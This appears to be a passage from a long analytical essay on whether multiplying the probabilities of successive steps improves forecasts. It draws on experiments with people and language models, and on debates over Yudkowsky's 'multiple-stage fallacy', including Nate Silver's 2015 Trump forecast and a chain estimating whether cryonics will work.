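The researchers did not report these products, but their averages are enough to calculate them. Each experiment had 45 students.

| True share of red squares | Direct, experiment 1 | Product, experiment 1 | Direct, experiment 2 | Product, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 11% | 17% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 37% | 51% | 37% |
| 80% | 80% | 71% | 78% | 71% |

("Red squares" stands for whichever colour and shape the question was about.) The products are much closer to the truth than the direct estimates when the true share is 10% or 40%. When it is 80%, the direct estimates are nearly right and the products are 9 points too low, because students underestimated both parts. In the first experiment, for instance, they judged a true 90% to be 86% and a true 89% to be 82%.

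So multiplication can improve probability judgments, at least when people have just seen the things they are judging. The students had evidence about each part and judged the parts fairly well. Wright, Saunders and Ayton's forecasters had to judge parts that were themselves uncertain events, and multiplication did not help them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish why their results differed, but error theory would predict these results if the forecasters' parts were harder to judge.

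Juslin gives another reason why multiplying may not help with poor information. When people have noisy evidence about the parts, such as a small sample, a weighted average is often as accurate as the formula from probability theory. Someone who multiplies correctly might then do no better than someone who combines the same judgments by intuition.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked 557 people online about 12 pairs of future events, such as NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. Different people judged the probability of the first event, of the second given the first, and of both together. The direct answers for both events averaged 43%, while the products of the other two judgments averaged 21%. The direct answer was 1.6 to 4.5 times the product for every pair. For five pairs, people gave both events a higher average probability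 than others gave the first event alone. At least for one-off events, it matters a good deal whether one multiplies or asks directly, but these data don't show which answer is more accurate.

The direct questions in all these experiments name every part, as in "What is the chance of A and B?", but someone directly estimating a risk often considers only the final outcome. In the bakery example, the question could be "Will we have bread today?", with no mention of the car or the opening hours. People who overestimate the chance of a list of events may not overestimate the chance of an outcome when nobody has listed the steps that lead to it. Research on conjunctions therefore supports multiplying the probabilities of steps once somebody has listed them, but it is weaker evidence that listing the steps is more accurate than judging the outcome directly.

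### Compression in judgments of the parts

The judgments of shapes that were too low when the truth was 89% or 90% may be examples of compression. Burns and Pearl also found a slight tendency toward compression. In 65% of cases, the true proportion was closer to 0 or 100% than the average estimate was. That is about 47 of the 72 proportions (six for each of 12 pairs), compared with about 36 if errors were equally likely to go either way.

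The marble experiments of Nilsson and colleagues give a stronger example. In the first experiment, two boxes each gave a solid marble 95% of the time and a striped one 5% of the time. On average, students put the chance of a solid marble at 83% and 82%, and the chance of a striped one at 24% and 27%. Overestimates of rare marbles mostly cancelled underestimates of common ones, so the average error for single marbles was only 3 or 4 points and hid a good deal of compression.

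Multiplying estimates compressed in this way gives a result that is too low when the steps are likely and too high when they are unlikely. The chance of drawing two solid marbles from these boxes is 90%, but the students' average estimates multiply to 68%. The chance of drawing two striped ones is 0.25%, but the estimates multiply to about 6.5%, which is 26 times too high. Each further step of the same kind adds to the error.

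Group averages can make individuals' estimates look more compressed than they are. Some students in the marble experiments gave such inconsistent answers that they seem to have been guessing, and a person who guesses at random will average about 50% whatever the truth is. A few such students could considerably raise the group's average estimate of a 5% chance. The estimates for single marbles were also closer to the truth in the second experiment, where students saw many more marbles before answering. For example, students who could see their earlier estimates put an 85% chance at 83%.

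Random error can produce both compression and the overly extreme direct probabilities that Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher found. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and people are equally likely to guess 20 points too low, exactly right, or 20 points too high. Because no answer can exceed 100%, their answers are 70%, 90% and 100%. The average is about 87%, which is less extreme than the truth, even though the people who answered 100% were too confident.

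Burns and Pearl started with events of known frequency and looked at how likely people said they were, while a calibration test starts with all the judgments of, say, 95% and measures how often they were right. So evidence that forecasters are overconfident doesn't rule out compression in their average judgments. Correcting every chain for compression would still be a mistake, because some of the judgments may not have this bias.

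### Adding probabilities can make them too high

Segmentation has its own bias when the segments are probabilities. In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues also asked, for example, what share of the shapes were red but not square. Adding that share to the share of red squares should give the share of red shapes.

| True share of red shapes | Direct estimate | Sum of the two cases |
|---|---|---|
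| 30% | 29% | 40% |
| 60% | 59% | 72% |
| 90% | 85% | 92% |

The sum was too high in all three rows, and less accurate than the direct estimate in the first two. The difference was much larger for the future events. People who judged the first event directly gave it an average probability of 46%, but the averages for its two cases added up to 85%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that describing a more specific event can bring to mind more evidence for it and so make it seem more likely.

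Sums are less reliable than error theory implies if people overestimate most of the cases. The form of a breakdown can also shift the answer in a predictable direction. Multiplying one group's judgments of the same future events gives about half the direct estimate of a conjunction, and adding them gives nearly twice the direct estimate of a single event. Someone who wants a low or high probability could therefore get it by choosing the form of the breakdown, without misreporting any judgment.

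### A newer test with a different formula

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) tested another way of breaking down estimates, using real events. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain estimated the chance that the British prime minister, Theresa May, would call an election within 30 days. They also estimated her chance of winning if she called one, and how high that chance would have to be for her to call it. Two similar questions concerned a new Coca-Cola drink and the tennis player Rafael Nadal.

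The researchers combined the last two judgments with four different formulas. Suppose someone thinks May has a 60% chance of winning and would call an election if her chance were at least 40%. In the simplest formula, she always calls one when her chance is high enough, so the probability of an election is 100%. Another divides 60 by 60 plus 40, which gives 60%. A third, which economists often use to model choices, gives 55%. The fourth depends on how much the forecaster knows about the subject. None of them multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, so the experiment doesn't test a probability chain.

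The first formula had a worse average Brier score than the direct forecasts, and the other three had better ones. But much of the improvement may have come from making the forecasts more cautious. The formula that gives 55% in the example can never give less than 27% or more than 73%, so it avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. With all four formulas, about half the forecasts scored worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. The 288 forecasts also covered only three events, and different outcomes could have changed the ranking.

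Gomez and colleagues also asked people for their direct forecast again after they had judged the parts. About three in ten answers changed, and the Brier scores of those answers improved by an average of 0.05. Thinking about the parts may therefore help people make a better direct estimate, even if they never combine the parts with a formula. Confirming this would require a comparison with people who simply answered the same question twice.

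## Evidence from forecasting practice and from language models

Professional forecasters often break problems into parts, but researchers have seldom tested whether this makes their forecasts more accurate. Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues' 2006 review of 25 years of research, *Judgmental forecasting*, found only a few studies that compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group forecasting directly. In a passage that niplav quotes, the review says that many other proposals for decomposition rested on "an act of faith" that it must help, or on the fact that it leaves a record that makes a forecast easier to defend.

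### Forecasting sales

The best results came from time series, such as a shop's daily sales. Edmundson (1990) had people estimate the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately, and then combined their answers. These forecasts were more accurate than direct ones and, according to Feddersen (2024) in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, about as accurate as statistical methods. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) studied series in which several special events, such as a promotion and a heatwave, affected the same period. People forecast better when they estimated each event's effect separately than when they estimated the combined effect.

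Feddersen gives an example of such a breakdown, for sales of a food product on Memorial Day 2016:

Sales = general level + time of year + day of week + holiday
= 72 − 28.4 − 16.5 + 43.1 = 70.2 units

This is a much easier task than multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. To judge the effect of Mondays, a forecaster can look at hundreds of past Mondays, but a one-off event has no such record. The forecaster also adds the parts instead of multiplying them, so errors in the same direction do not compound. People also tend to see patterns in random fluctuations, and having to separate the trend from the noise may correct that mistake. The time-series studies are therefore good evidence for decomposing a sales forecast but weak evidence for multiplying a chain of probabilities.

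Even for sales, letting people work on the parts doesn't always help. In Feddersen's own experiment, 230 online workers reviewed a computer's 14-day sales forecasts and could change them. One group saw only the forecast, another also saw its components, and a third could edit the components. On average, the groups' final forecasts had errors 7%, 5% and 8% larger than the computer's, and the differences between groups were not significant. Errors varied most among people who could edit the components, probably because redrawing the general level changes all 14 days at once. But none of the groups had information that the computer lacked, so they had little chance of improving on its forecasts. Edmundson's participants made their own forecasts, so a breakdown had more chance of helping them.

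Lawrence and colleagues also repeat a warning from Goodwin and Wright (1993) that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or if making many judgments tires people out. The later steps of a long probability chain are unfamiliar in this way, because forecasters have to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have happened.

### What superforecasters do

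Superforecasters are people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified as unusually accurate in large forecasting tournaments. *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*, from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of this research, reports that they begin hard questions by splitting them into smaller ones. It advises readers to estimate the answer to each smaller question independently and then combine them. Gomez and colleagues note that Tetlock and Dan Gardner also consider this habit, which they call Fermitisation, a key to superforecasters' success.

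That is evidence that good forecasters use decomposition, but only indirect evidence that it makes them more accurate. Superforecasters may also know more, search harder and revise their forecasts more often. Testing whether decomposition helps them would require randomly assigning some of them to forecast without it, and Good Judgment reports no such comparison.

It is also unclear which kind of decomposition they use. Gomez and colleagues describe it as judging an event under each of several circumstances, which is conditioned assessment, while Good Judgment's instructions could apply to almost any kind. The advice to estimate each part independently works for the parts of a quantity but, taken literally, is wrong for a probability chain, as the two-coin example showed.

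### Forecasting an opponent's decision

Many questions in forecasting tournaments are about what a particular person or group will decide, such as whether a prime minister will resign. In April 2019, Gomez and colleagues tested a breakdown designed for such decisions in an experiment with questions about Theresa May calling an election. The formulas tended to improve the forecasts of people who were doing badly and to make the best forecasts worse. This fits Baron's argument that decomposition helps when a person's thinking is otherwise poor.

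Participants' direct forecasts in the experiment also often conflicted with their own views of the parts. Someone who thinks May's chance of winning is higher than the chance she would need before calling an election should put the probability that she calls one above 50%, or below 50% if they think her chance of winning is lower than that. About 30% of the first direct forecasts broke this rule, and 64% of participants broke it at least once.

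Gomez and colleagues then averaged the recombined forecasts of the roughly 35 people who had been consistent on all three questions. The average had a Brier score of 0.194, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But averaging usually improves forecasts whether or not they were decomposed, so testing the effect of decomposition requires a comparison with the average of the same people's direct forecasts.

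### Language models that multiply quantities

Language models are convenient test subjects because a researcher can ask a model for a direct estimate and a decomposed one in separate sessions, so that neither answer influences the other. A person remembers the first answer while giving the second. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best forecasting systems built on these models are now competitive with expert human forecasters. However, models can differ from people in what they know and how they use a breakdown.

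In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know exactly. In one condition, the models listed factors and a program multiplied them. This increased the average error of teams of three by 0.54 on the base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Adding a list of reference values made the estimates even worse.

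Because a program did the multiplication, bad arithmetic can't explain the result. Fortuna and Bertalanič blame the choice of factors, and point out that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong intuition. In another condition, each model followed one of five decomposition templates without using a program to multiply its factors. This reduced the error by a factor of about 1.3, but the gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six changes. The baseline models already reasoned in writing, which makes this a fairer test of decomposition than a comparison with instant guesses.

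When asked directly, all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the change coming at about two million. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected this pattern in people but had not tested it for very small numbers. Combining 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because the answers to a given question mostly shared the same error. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so their answers are not independent judgments.

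These were small models with their extended reasoning switched off, and the best current models may choose factors much better. Errors multiply in the same way when people break down an estimate, but the size of the models' loss in accuracy doesn't show how well people would do. In the 1994 experiment, where decomposition greatly improved estimates of some large quantities, the researchers had written the breakdowns.

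### Whether consistent probabilities are more accurate

Calculating a probability from its parts makes a set of judgments consistent, so evidence on whether consistency improves accuracy is relevant. Yuan and colleagues used a system based on GPT-5.1, with access to web search, to forecast 1,587 events and other events logically related to them. For example, a candidate can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. The system often broke such rules when it judged the events separately.

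The researchers compared several ways of improving the forecasts. Adjusting the probabilities mathematically until they obeyed the rules reduced the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile them also made them consistent, but increased the score by 4.0%. A model that the researchers had trained to read the reasoning behind the forecasts and reconcile them reduced the score most, by 9.3%. Averaging ten forecasts of the same event reduced it by 6.6% but left many inconsistencies.

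Consistency by itself therefore did little to improve accuracy, much as in the laboratory experiments on compound forecasts. Most of the gain from the trained model depended on the reasoning, since the reduction fell to 2.7% when the model was given only the probabilities. The experiment did not test chains, because its rules covered opposites, sets of alternatives and events that imply one another, but not conditional probabilities.

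### Choosing the parts in advance

Someone who breaks a forecast into parts has to decide which sub-questions matter before answering them. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this for their own forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events. The models had to name the sub-questions on which repeated forecasts would disagree and which could change the conclusion. Their lists overlapped with the list of disagreements that actually appeared less than if the items had been shuffled between the lists at random.

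For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, one predicted question was whether free throws would be decisive, while one actual disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The predicted question is much broader, which may explain some of the mismatch. A good breakdown also needs to include important steps on which the forecasts don't differ. So the experiment shows that models are bad at predicting where their forecasts will differ, but not whether their breakdowns are inaccurate. It also doesn't measure whether people are any better at predicting these differences.

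Developers of forecasting systems already give models rules about decomposition. The instructions in *AlphaBet* (2026), a system for training forecasting agents, tell the agent to use code for chained conditional probabilities and never to combine probabilities without it. They also tell it to calculate only with numbers it found in its research, since "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess", so an agent following this rule would not multiply probabilities it had made up. These instructions do not test whether the method works.

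### Starting from data and adjusting the odds

Another way to use parts is to start with a probability based on data and adjust it for each new piece of evidence. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built a system that does this with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen:

final odds = base odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

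Each LR is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a piece of evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose past prices give a share a 20% chance of reaching some level, or odds of 0.25. If one development has a likelihood ratio of 2 and another has a ratio of 0.8, the final odds are 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, a probability of about 29%. A probability chain also multiplies its inputs, but an extra step in a chain can't raise the result, whereas an extra piece of evidence can raise or lower it.

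With GPT-5.4, the system had a Brier score of 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.134 for the same model searching the web and weighing the evidence in prose. On another market, Kalshi, the scores were 0.087 and 0.103. But the system also searched differently and used statistical models, so these gains can't all come from the formula. A smaller comparison, on 37 events, changed only how the system combined the evidence:

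| Method of combining the evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the odds | 0.0764 |
| Adding to or subtracting from the probability | 0.0807 |
| Weighing the evidence in prose | 0.0815 |

The difference between multiplying and prose is too small to mean much with 37 events. If one forecast of an event that didn't happen changed from 70% to 50%, the average score would improve by 0.0065, more than the difference of 0.0051.

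Most of the system's accuracy seems to come from the starting probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.098, and adjusting it improved the score only to 0.094. A person could use the same formula, but would need good data for the starting point and good judgment of the ratios. In an audit of forecasts about share prices, GPT-5.4 adjusted in the right direction 73% of the time, and overstated the effect of the evidence more often than it understated it.

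### Sub-questions as extra research

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, ran the largest of these tests to compare forecasts with and without sub-questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) randomly chose 500 questions about events in late 2025. For each one, an AI agent wrote three to five informative sub-questions, which GPT-5 researched and forecast. Gemini 3 Pro then read the answers along with the original research and gave a final probability, without multiplying the sub-forecasts or combining them by any other formula.

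| | Brier score (95% interval) | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sub-questions | 0.141 (0.122–0.161) | 0.026 | 0.091 |
| With sub-questions | 0.132 (0.115–0.149) | 0.008 | 0.083 |

When Bosse and colleagues resampled the data, the forecasts with sub-questions scored better in 94.4% of the resamples. They call the improvement significant, but it falls just short of the usual 95% threshold, even for a one-sided test. The gain came entirely from better calibration. Resolution, which measures how well the model separates likelier events from less likely ones, got slightly worse.

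Part of the calibration gain may be chance. On the full set of 1,499 questions, the same forecaster without sub-questions had a calibration error of only 0.013. Lower forecasts also tend to score better on this set, because only 29% of the events happened, while the models' forecasts averaged 37% to 42%. Correcting an average overestimate of eight percentage points would by itself reduce the Brier score by about 0.006, or two-thirds of the reported gain. A method that tends to lower probabilities could therefore do well on such questions without being better in general.

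The forecasts with sub-questions also drew on extra research that GPT-5 did two days later. A fair comparison would give the direct forecaster the same extra time and searches. The result suggests that human forecasters may benefit from investigating sub-questions before making a direct judgment, but it doesn't show whether they should multiply the answers.

Niplav once suggested that four forecasters could test probability chains in under six hours by making 70 forecasts, some decomposed and some not. If there were 35 forecasts of each kind and their scores varied as much as FutureSearch's, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.05, more than five times the difference FutureSearch found. A test on people would need many more forecasts to detect a difference that small.

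### Prompts that ask for a breakdown

Simply telling a model to break a question down seems to do little for its accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) tested 37 prompts against a plain request for a probability. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions about events in December 2024. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score, and how far the forecasts were from 50% on average.

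| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 13.4 |
| Chain of thought (reason step by step) | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | 16.2 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 16.7 |
| Fermi estimate | +0.008 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |

Of these changes, only the harm from the Bayesian prompt was statistically significant. For event decomposition, the published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.004 to +0.018, so an improvement as large as FutureSearch's is unlikely under these conditions. The average forecast was 46.0% with the decomposition prompt and 45.3% with the plain request, so asking for a breakdown did not lower the average probability.

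The Bayesian prompt's poor result is surprising because Cao and colleagues' system, which is also Bayesian, did well. The most likely explanation is that their system had current data, code for the arithmetic and checks against counting the same evidence twice. The models in the prompt experiment had only the question and what they had learned in training, and the Bayesian prompt seems mainly to have made their forecasts more extreme. Their average scores, between 0.208 and 0.227, were not much better than the score for always answering 50%. The experiment is therefore evidence about decomposition by poorly informed forecasters, and a knowledgeable person might gain more from decomposing a question.

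### The GPT-4 test of 2024

Only the oldest of these language model experiments used a true probability chain. Niplav took 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked GPT-4 for a direct probability and, separately, for a chain whose steps it chose itself. The average log score was −0.206 for the chains and −0.439 for the direct forecasts (closer to zero is better). With natural logarithms, these averages correspond to a typical probability for the actual outcome of about 81% from the chains and 64% from the direct forecasts.

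The difference is large, and niplav had put a 75% chance on the opposite result. But the direct prompt told GPT-4 to give only the probability, with "no other words or explanation", while the other prompt made it write out its reasoning. GPT-4 did much of its reasoning by writing, so the direct prompt left it little chance to reason. The test therefore can't separate the effect of multiplying from that of longer reasoning. It is an even weaker guide to human judgment, because a person told to write only a number can still think first.

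The sample was also small, and a few confident mistakes can lower an average log score a lot. Giving a 1% chance to something that happens lowers the average over 100 questions by 0.046, so about five such mistakes among the direct forecasts could account for the whole difference. The choice of questions may also have favoured the chains. Only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so multiplying could have improved the score just by lowering forecasts that were too high.

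Niplav suggested comparing the chain with a prompt that just tells the model to think step by step, and gave a 55% chance that the simpler prompt would win. Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment comes close to that comparison. Step-by-step reasoning beat event decomposition by 0.018 in Brier score, although neither differed significantly from the plain request. Niplav's best guess was that multiplying pushes probabilities too close to zero, but that thinking more carefully about the question more than makes up for it.

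## The charge that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low

Niplav's guess that multiplication pushes probabilities too close to zero is a mild version of an older complaint. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Somebody lists several stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them and ends up with a small number. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never reasoned this way and advised others not to. His complaint has four parts:

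1. People do not condition enough. Each probability should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, and even people who know this find it hard to imagine how much they would have changed their minds by then.
2. They omit other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages need not happen at all.
3. They give middling probabilities, so a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.
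4. Sceptics who want a low answer are tempted to list more stages.

The chain rule is a theorem, and nothing in this list contradicts it. Yudkowsky objects to how people choose the stages and assign probabilities to them. In a comment on a repost of the essay, one reader objected that the name is ambiguous, because "fallacy" could mean either using stages or using them badly. If it means using them badly, a critic has to show which stage or probability is wrong.

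### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast about an election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style article, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each:

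0.5⁶ = 0.016, or about 2%

By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25% (0.5 × 0.5). Trump went on to win it.

Trump's win alone proves little. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and people remember this forecast because it failed. According to Fortune (2016), Silver and his team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates who faded. A six-stage forecast of 2% for either of them would have looked good afterwards. Silver later said he should have started from 10–12%, which would make Trump's win five or six times as likely as the 2% forecast did. The win is therefore some evidence against the 2%, but it doesn't show whether the error came from multiplying or from the numbers he multiplied.

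The market price in March is better evidence, because it tests the later probabilities directly. Even so, it is not decisive. A conditional probability of 25% is an average over all the ways in which Trump might have passed four stages, from scraping through to winning easily. If 25% was the right average, there was still up to a one-in-three chance that he would be at 75% or higher by that point. (Any more than that, and the average would have to exceed 25%.)

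The last two stages account for only part of the error. Replacing their combined probability with the market's 74%, and leaving the first four stages at 50% each, raises the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.6%. To reach 12%, each of the first four would also have to rise to about 63%, a modest change.

The source of the 50% figures is a more serious problem. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with Silver's own verdict that he had not built a real statistical model, and added that clear signs in the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, suggested a simple check that Silver could have made at the start. All 17 candidates faced similar obstacles. If each had a 2% chance, the total would be only 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win. With equal chances,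 each would have had about 6%.

Silver could answer that the candidates were not equal. A favourite with an 80% chance at each stage would have had a 26% chance overall, leaving less for everyone else. But Trump was leading the polls, so giving him a third of the average candidate's chance needed a good argument, and assigning 50% to each of six stages isn't one. The case is fairly strong evidence that Silver chose poor numbers, but weak evidence about multiplying probabilities in general.

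### Routes that the chain omits

Let c be the chance that every step happens and leads to the outcome, and let r be the chance of the outcome if at least one step fails. Then:

P(outcome) = c + (1 − c) × r

A probability chain calculates only c. Even if every number in it is right, the answer is a lower bound on the chance of the outcome. The two are equal only if r is zero, which means that every step is necessary. (If people overrate some of the steps, their answer may be too high and is not a bound on anything.)

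The smaller the chain's answer, the more the omission matters. The table assumes the outcome has a 2% chance of happening some other way when the chain fails.

| Chance from the chain | Actual chance | Chain too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31.4% | 1.05 |
| 3% | 4.9% | 1.6 |
| 0.3% | 2.3% | 7.6 |

Someone whose chain of steps gives 30% can more or less ignore a 2% alternative, but if the chain gives 0.3%, the alternative accounts for most of the risk and more work on the steps would be wasted.

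Yudkowsky did not think that omitted routes played a critical role in Silver's forecast, but it did omit some. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam point out that a candidate can lose one stage and stay in the race. The sixth stage, the endgame, was also partly redundant with the fifth. According to Arbital, Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention. The sixth stage is close to a formality in that case, yet Silver gave it 50%, which halved his final estimate.

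Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen at death can later be revived. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and said it omitted other routes. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had considered them. In his chain of stages, he had assumed that revival would mean scanning the brain and running it on a computer. The obvious alternative is to revive the body itself, but he put the chance of success at under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are toxic. He thought other suggestions, such as copies of a person in parallel universes, were even less likely.

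The form of this reply is good because it gives the alternative a number that others can dispute. Whether 0.1% is negligible depends on the result of multiplying the stages. Adding 0.1% would hardly change a result of 5%, but it would double a result of 0.1%.

Others think critics make too much of this problem. In the LessWrong post *Multiple stages of fallacy*, AronT (2023) considers chains with five premises, such as Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk. Five premises can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the chain counts only the one in which all are true. AronT still puts fairly little probability on an AI catastrophe in which some premise fails. Omitting many combinations matters little if nearly all of them are unlikely to end in the outcome.

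### Middling probabilities

The claim about compression is the easiest of the four to check by arithmetic. Suppose people pull every probability a quarter of the way towards 50%, about as much as students did in the first marble experiment. A true 95% then becomes about 84%. The table shows the effect on a chain of six equally probable steps.

| True chance of each step | Judged chance | True product | Judged product | Error |
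|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 2.1 times too low |
| 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.8 times too low |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.016 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.00006 | 0.0004 | 6.8 times too high |

Yudkowsky is therefore right only about chains of likely steps. Multiplying the estimates for unlikely steps also gives a tiny number, which may be why it looks like an example of the fallacy, but that number is still higher than the true value.

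When a chain has both likely and unlikely steps, the effect of compression on one unlikely step can offset its effect on many likely ones. The same compression turns a true 10% into 20%, which doubles the product, and a true 90% into 80%, which lowers the product by only 11%. In a chain with one step of 10% and six of 90%, the two effects almost cancel, and compression lowers the answer only from 5.3% to 5.2%. So compression lowers the answer only when most of the steps are more likely than not, and sometimes only when nearly all of them are.

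Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. In March 2016 the market's 74% was consistent with, for example, a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without a market to support them, both numbers would have sounded overconfident. But a person who won't use numbers this high can't get a high answer from a long chain. Ten steps of 95% multiply to 60%. If a cautious forecaster lowers each step to 84%, the product is about 17%, which is a rather confident forecast that the event won't happen.

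One commenter objected that psychologists usually find people overconfident, so it seems odd to accuse people of giving probabilities too close to 50%. But Yudkowsky's claim is about the steps, and someone who is underconfident about likely steps can end up overconfident that the outcome won't happen. Another commenter, Buck, saw no particular evidence that this happens often and was much more worried about people who trust tenuous, oversimplified models. A chain of steps can also be such a model if it leaves out important steps or other routes to the outcome.

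### Adding more stages

Splitting a stage in two should not change the answer. A stage with a 90% chance can become one with a 95% chance followed by one with a 94.7% chance, and the product is still 90%. The answer falls only if people give each new stage a number that sounds sensible on its own. With the compression used above, even a stage that is certain to happen gets 87.5%. Adding ten such stages would cut the answer to about a quarter of what it should be.

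Adding stages can also make a disaster look likely. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a chain in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. Someone with no particular view about 2093 might think 99% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of surviving that year. But at 99% for every year, the chance of surviving the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of disaster is about 63%. Someone who believes the risk over the century is 10% has to give each year about 99.9%, and few people have any feeling for the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

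An optimist can thus list the steps required for a catastrophe, and a pessimist can do the same for survival. One check is to write both chains. If each covers every route to its outcome, the two answers should add up to 100%. If they add up to much less, at least one of the chains gives its likely steps too little probability.

Kaufman's cryonics estimate did have a problem of this kind. His first version included several catch-all categories for things he had not thought of, which together gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons" and so cut his estimate by three quarters. He removed most of this in a second version, after discussions had made him more confident that his list was complete. He also dropped steps he thought very likely to succeed. According to Kaufman, Yudkowsky still considered the revised model a trick for manipulating people's biases.

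Kaufman also rejected the suggestion that he was motivated to reach a low answer. He wrote that he wanted cryonics to work and that, before building the model, he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up. Setting the threshold in advance was sensible because it kept him from moving it once he saw the answer. But someone with no motive can still list too many catch-all categories, as Kaufman did in the first version of his model.

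### Imagining that the earlier steps have happened

The claim about conditioning is harder to test, because it concerns what someone would believe in a situation that has not arisen. The two-coin example showed how successes can raise the chance of further successes. Silver's forecast may have gone wrong for the same reason.

Suppose that in August 2015 a forecaster sees an 80% chance that Trump is a weak candidate, with a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 20% chance that he is a strong one, with a 90% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 50%, as in Silver's forecast. Each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chance of passing each later stage should be higher than 50%.

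| Stage | Chance that Trump is strong, given the stages passed | Chance of passing this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% |

The six probabilities in the last column multiply to 11%, seven times the result of using 50% for every stage. The last two multiply to 72%, close to the market's price in March. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence of what Silver was thinking, but they show that a forecaster could start at 50% for the first stage and, without contradiction, think after four successes that Trump would probably win.

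A forecaster who remembers to condition can still get an answer that is far too low. If they raise each later probability only half as far above 50% as the table requires, they get 4.6%, which is less than half the correct answer. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam similarly argue, without giving numbers, that the strength of the dependence between stages is unknown but can dominate the answer.

AronT considers this the main reason chains give low answers and offers two explanations for it. The first is that a few general assumptions shape a person's judgment of many steps. For example, someone may doubt that incentives are powerful enough to make companies build dangerous AI, and for the same reason doubt that companies would deploy it carelessly. If companies do build it, that person should revise both the prediction and the assumption behind it, but people tend to revise only the prediction.

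The second explanation is about disagreement. People usually estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe because someone else thinks it is high. Each step that happens is evidence for that other person's way of thinking, even if one doesn't understand it well enough to use it. AronT compares this with a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then on Walmart, then on Pfizer. The trader should hesitate before doing the same with Boeing, even if the reasons for the four trades are unrelated. The trader still doesn't know how to value Boeing, but has some evidence that the market may be pricing stocks better than the trader does.

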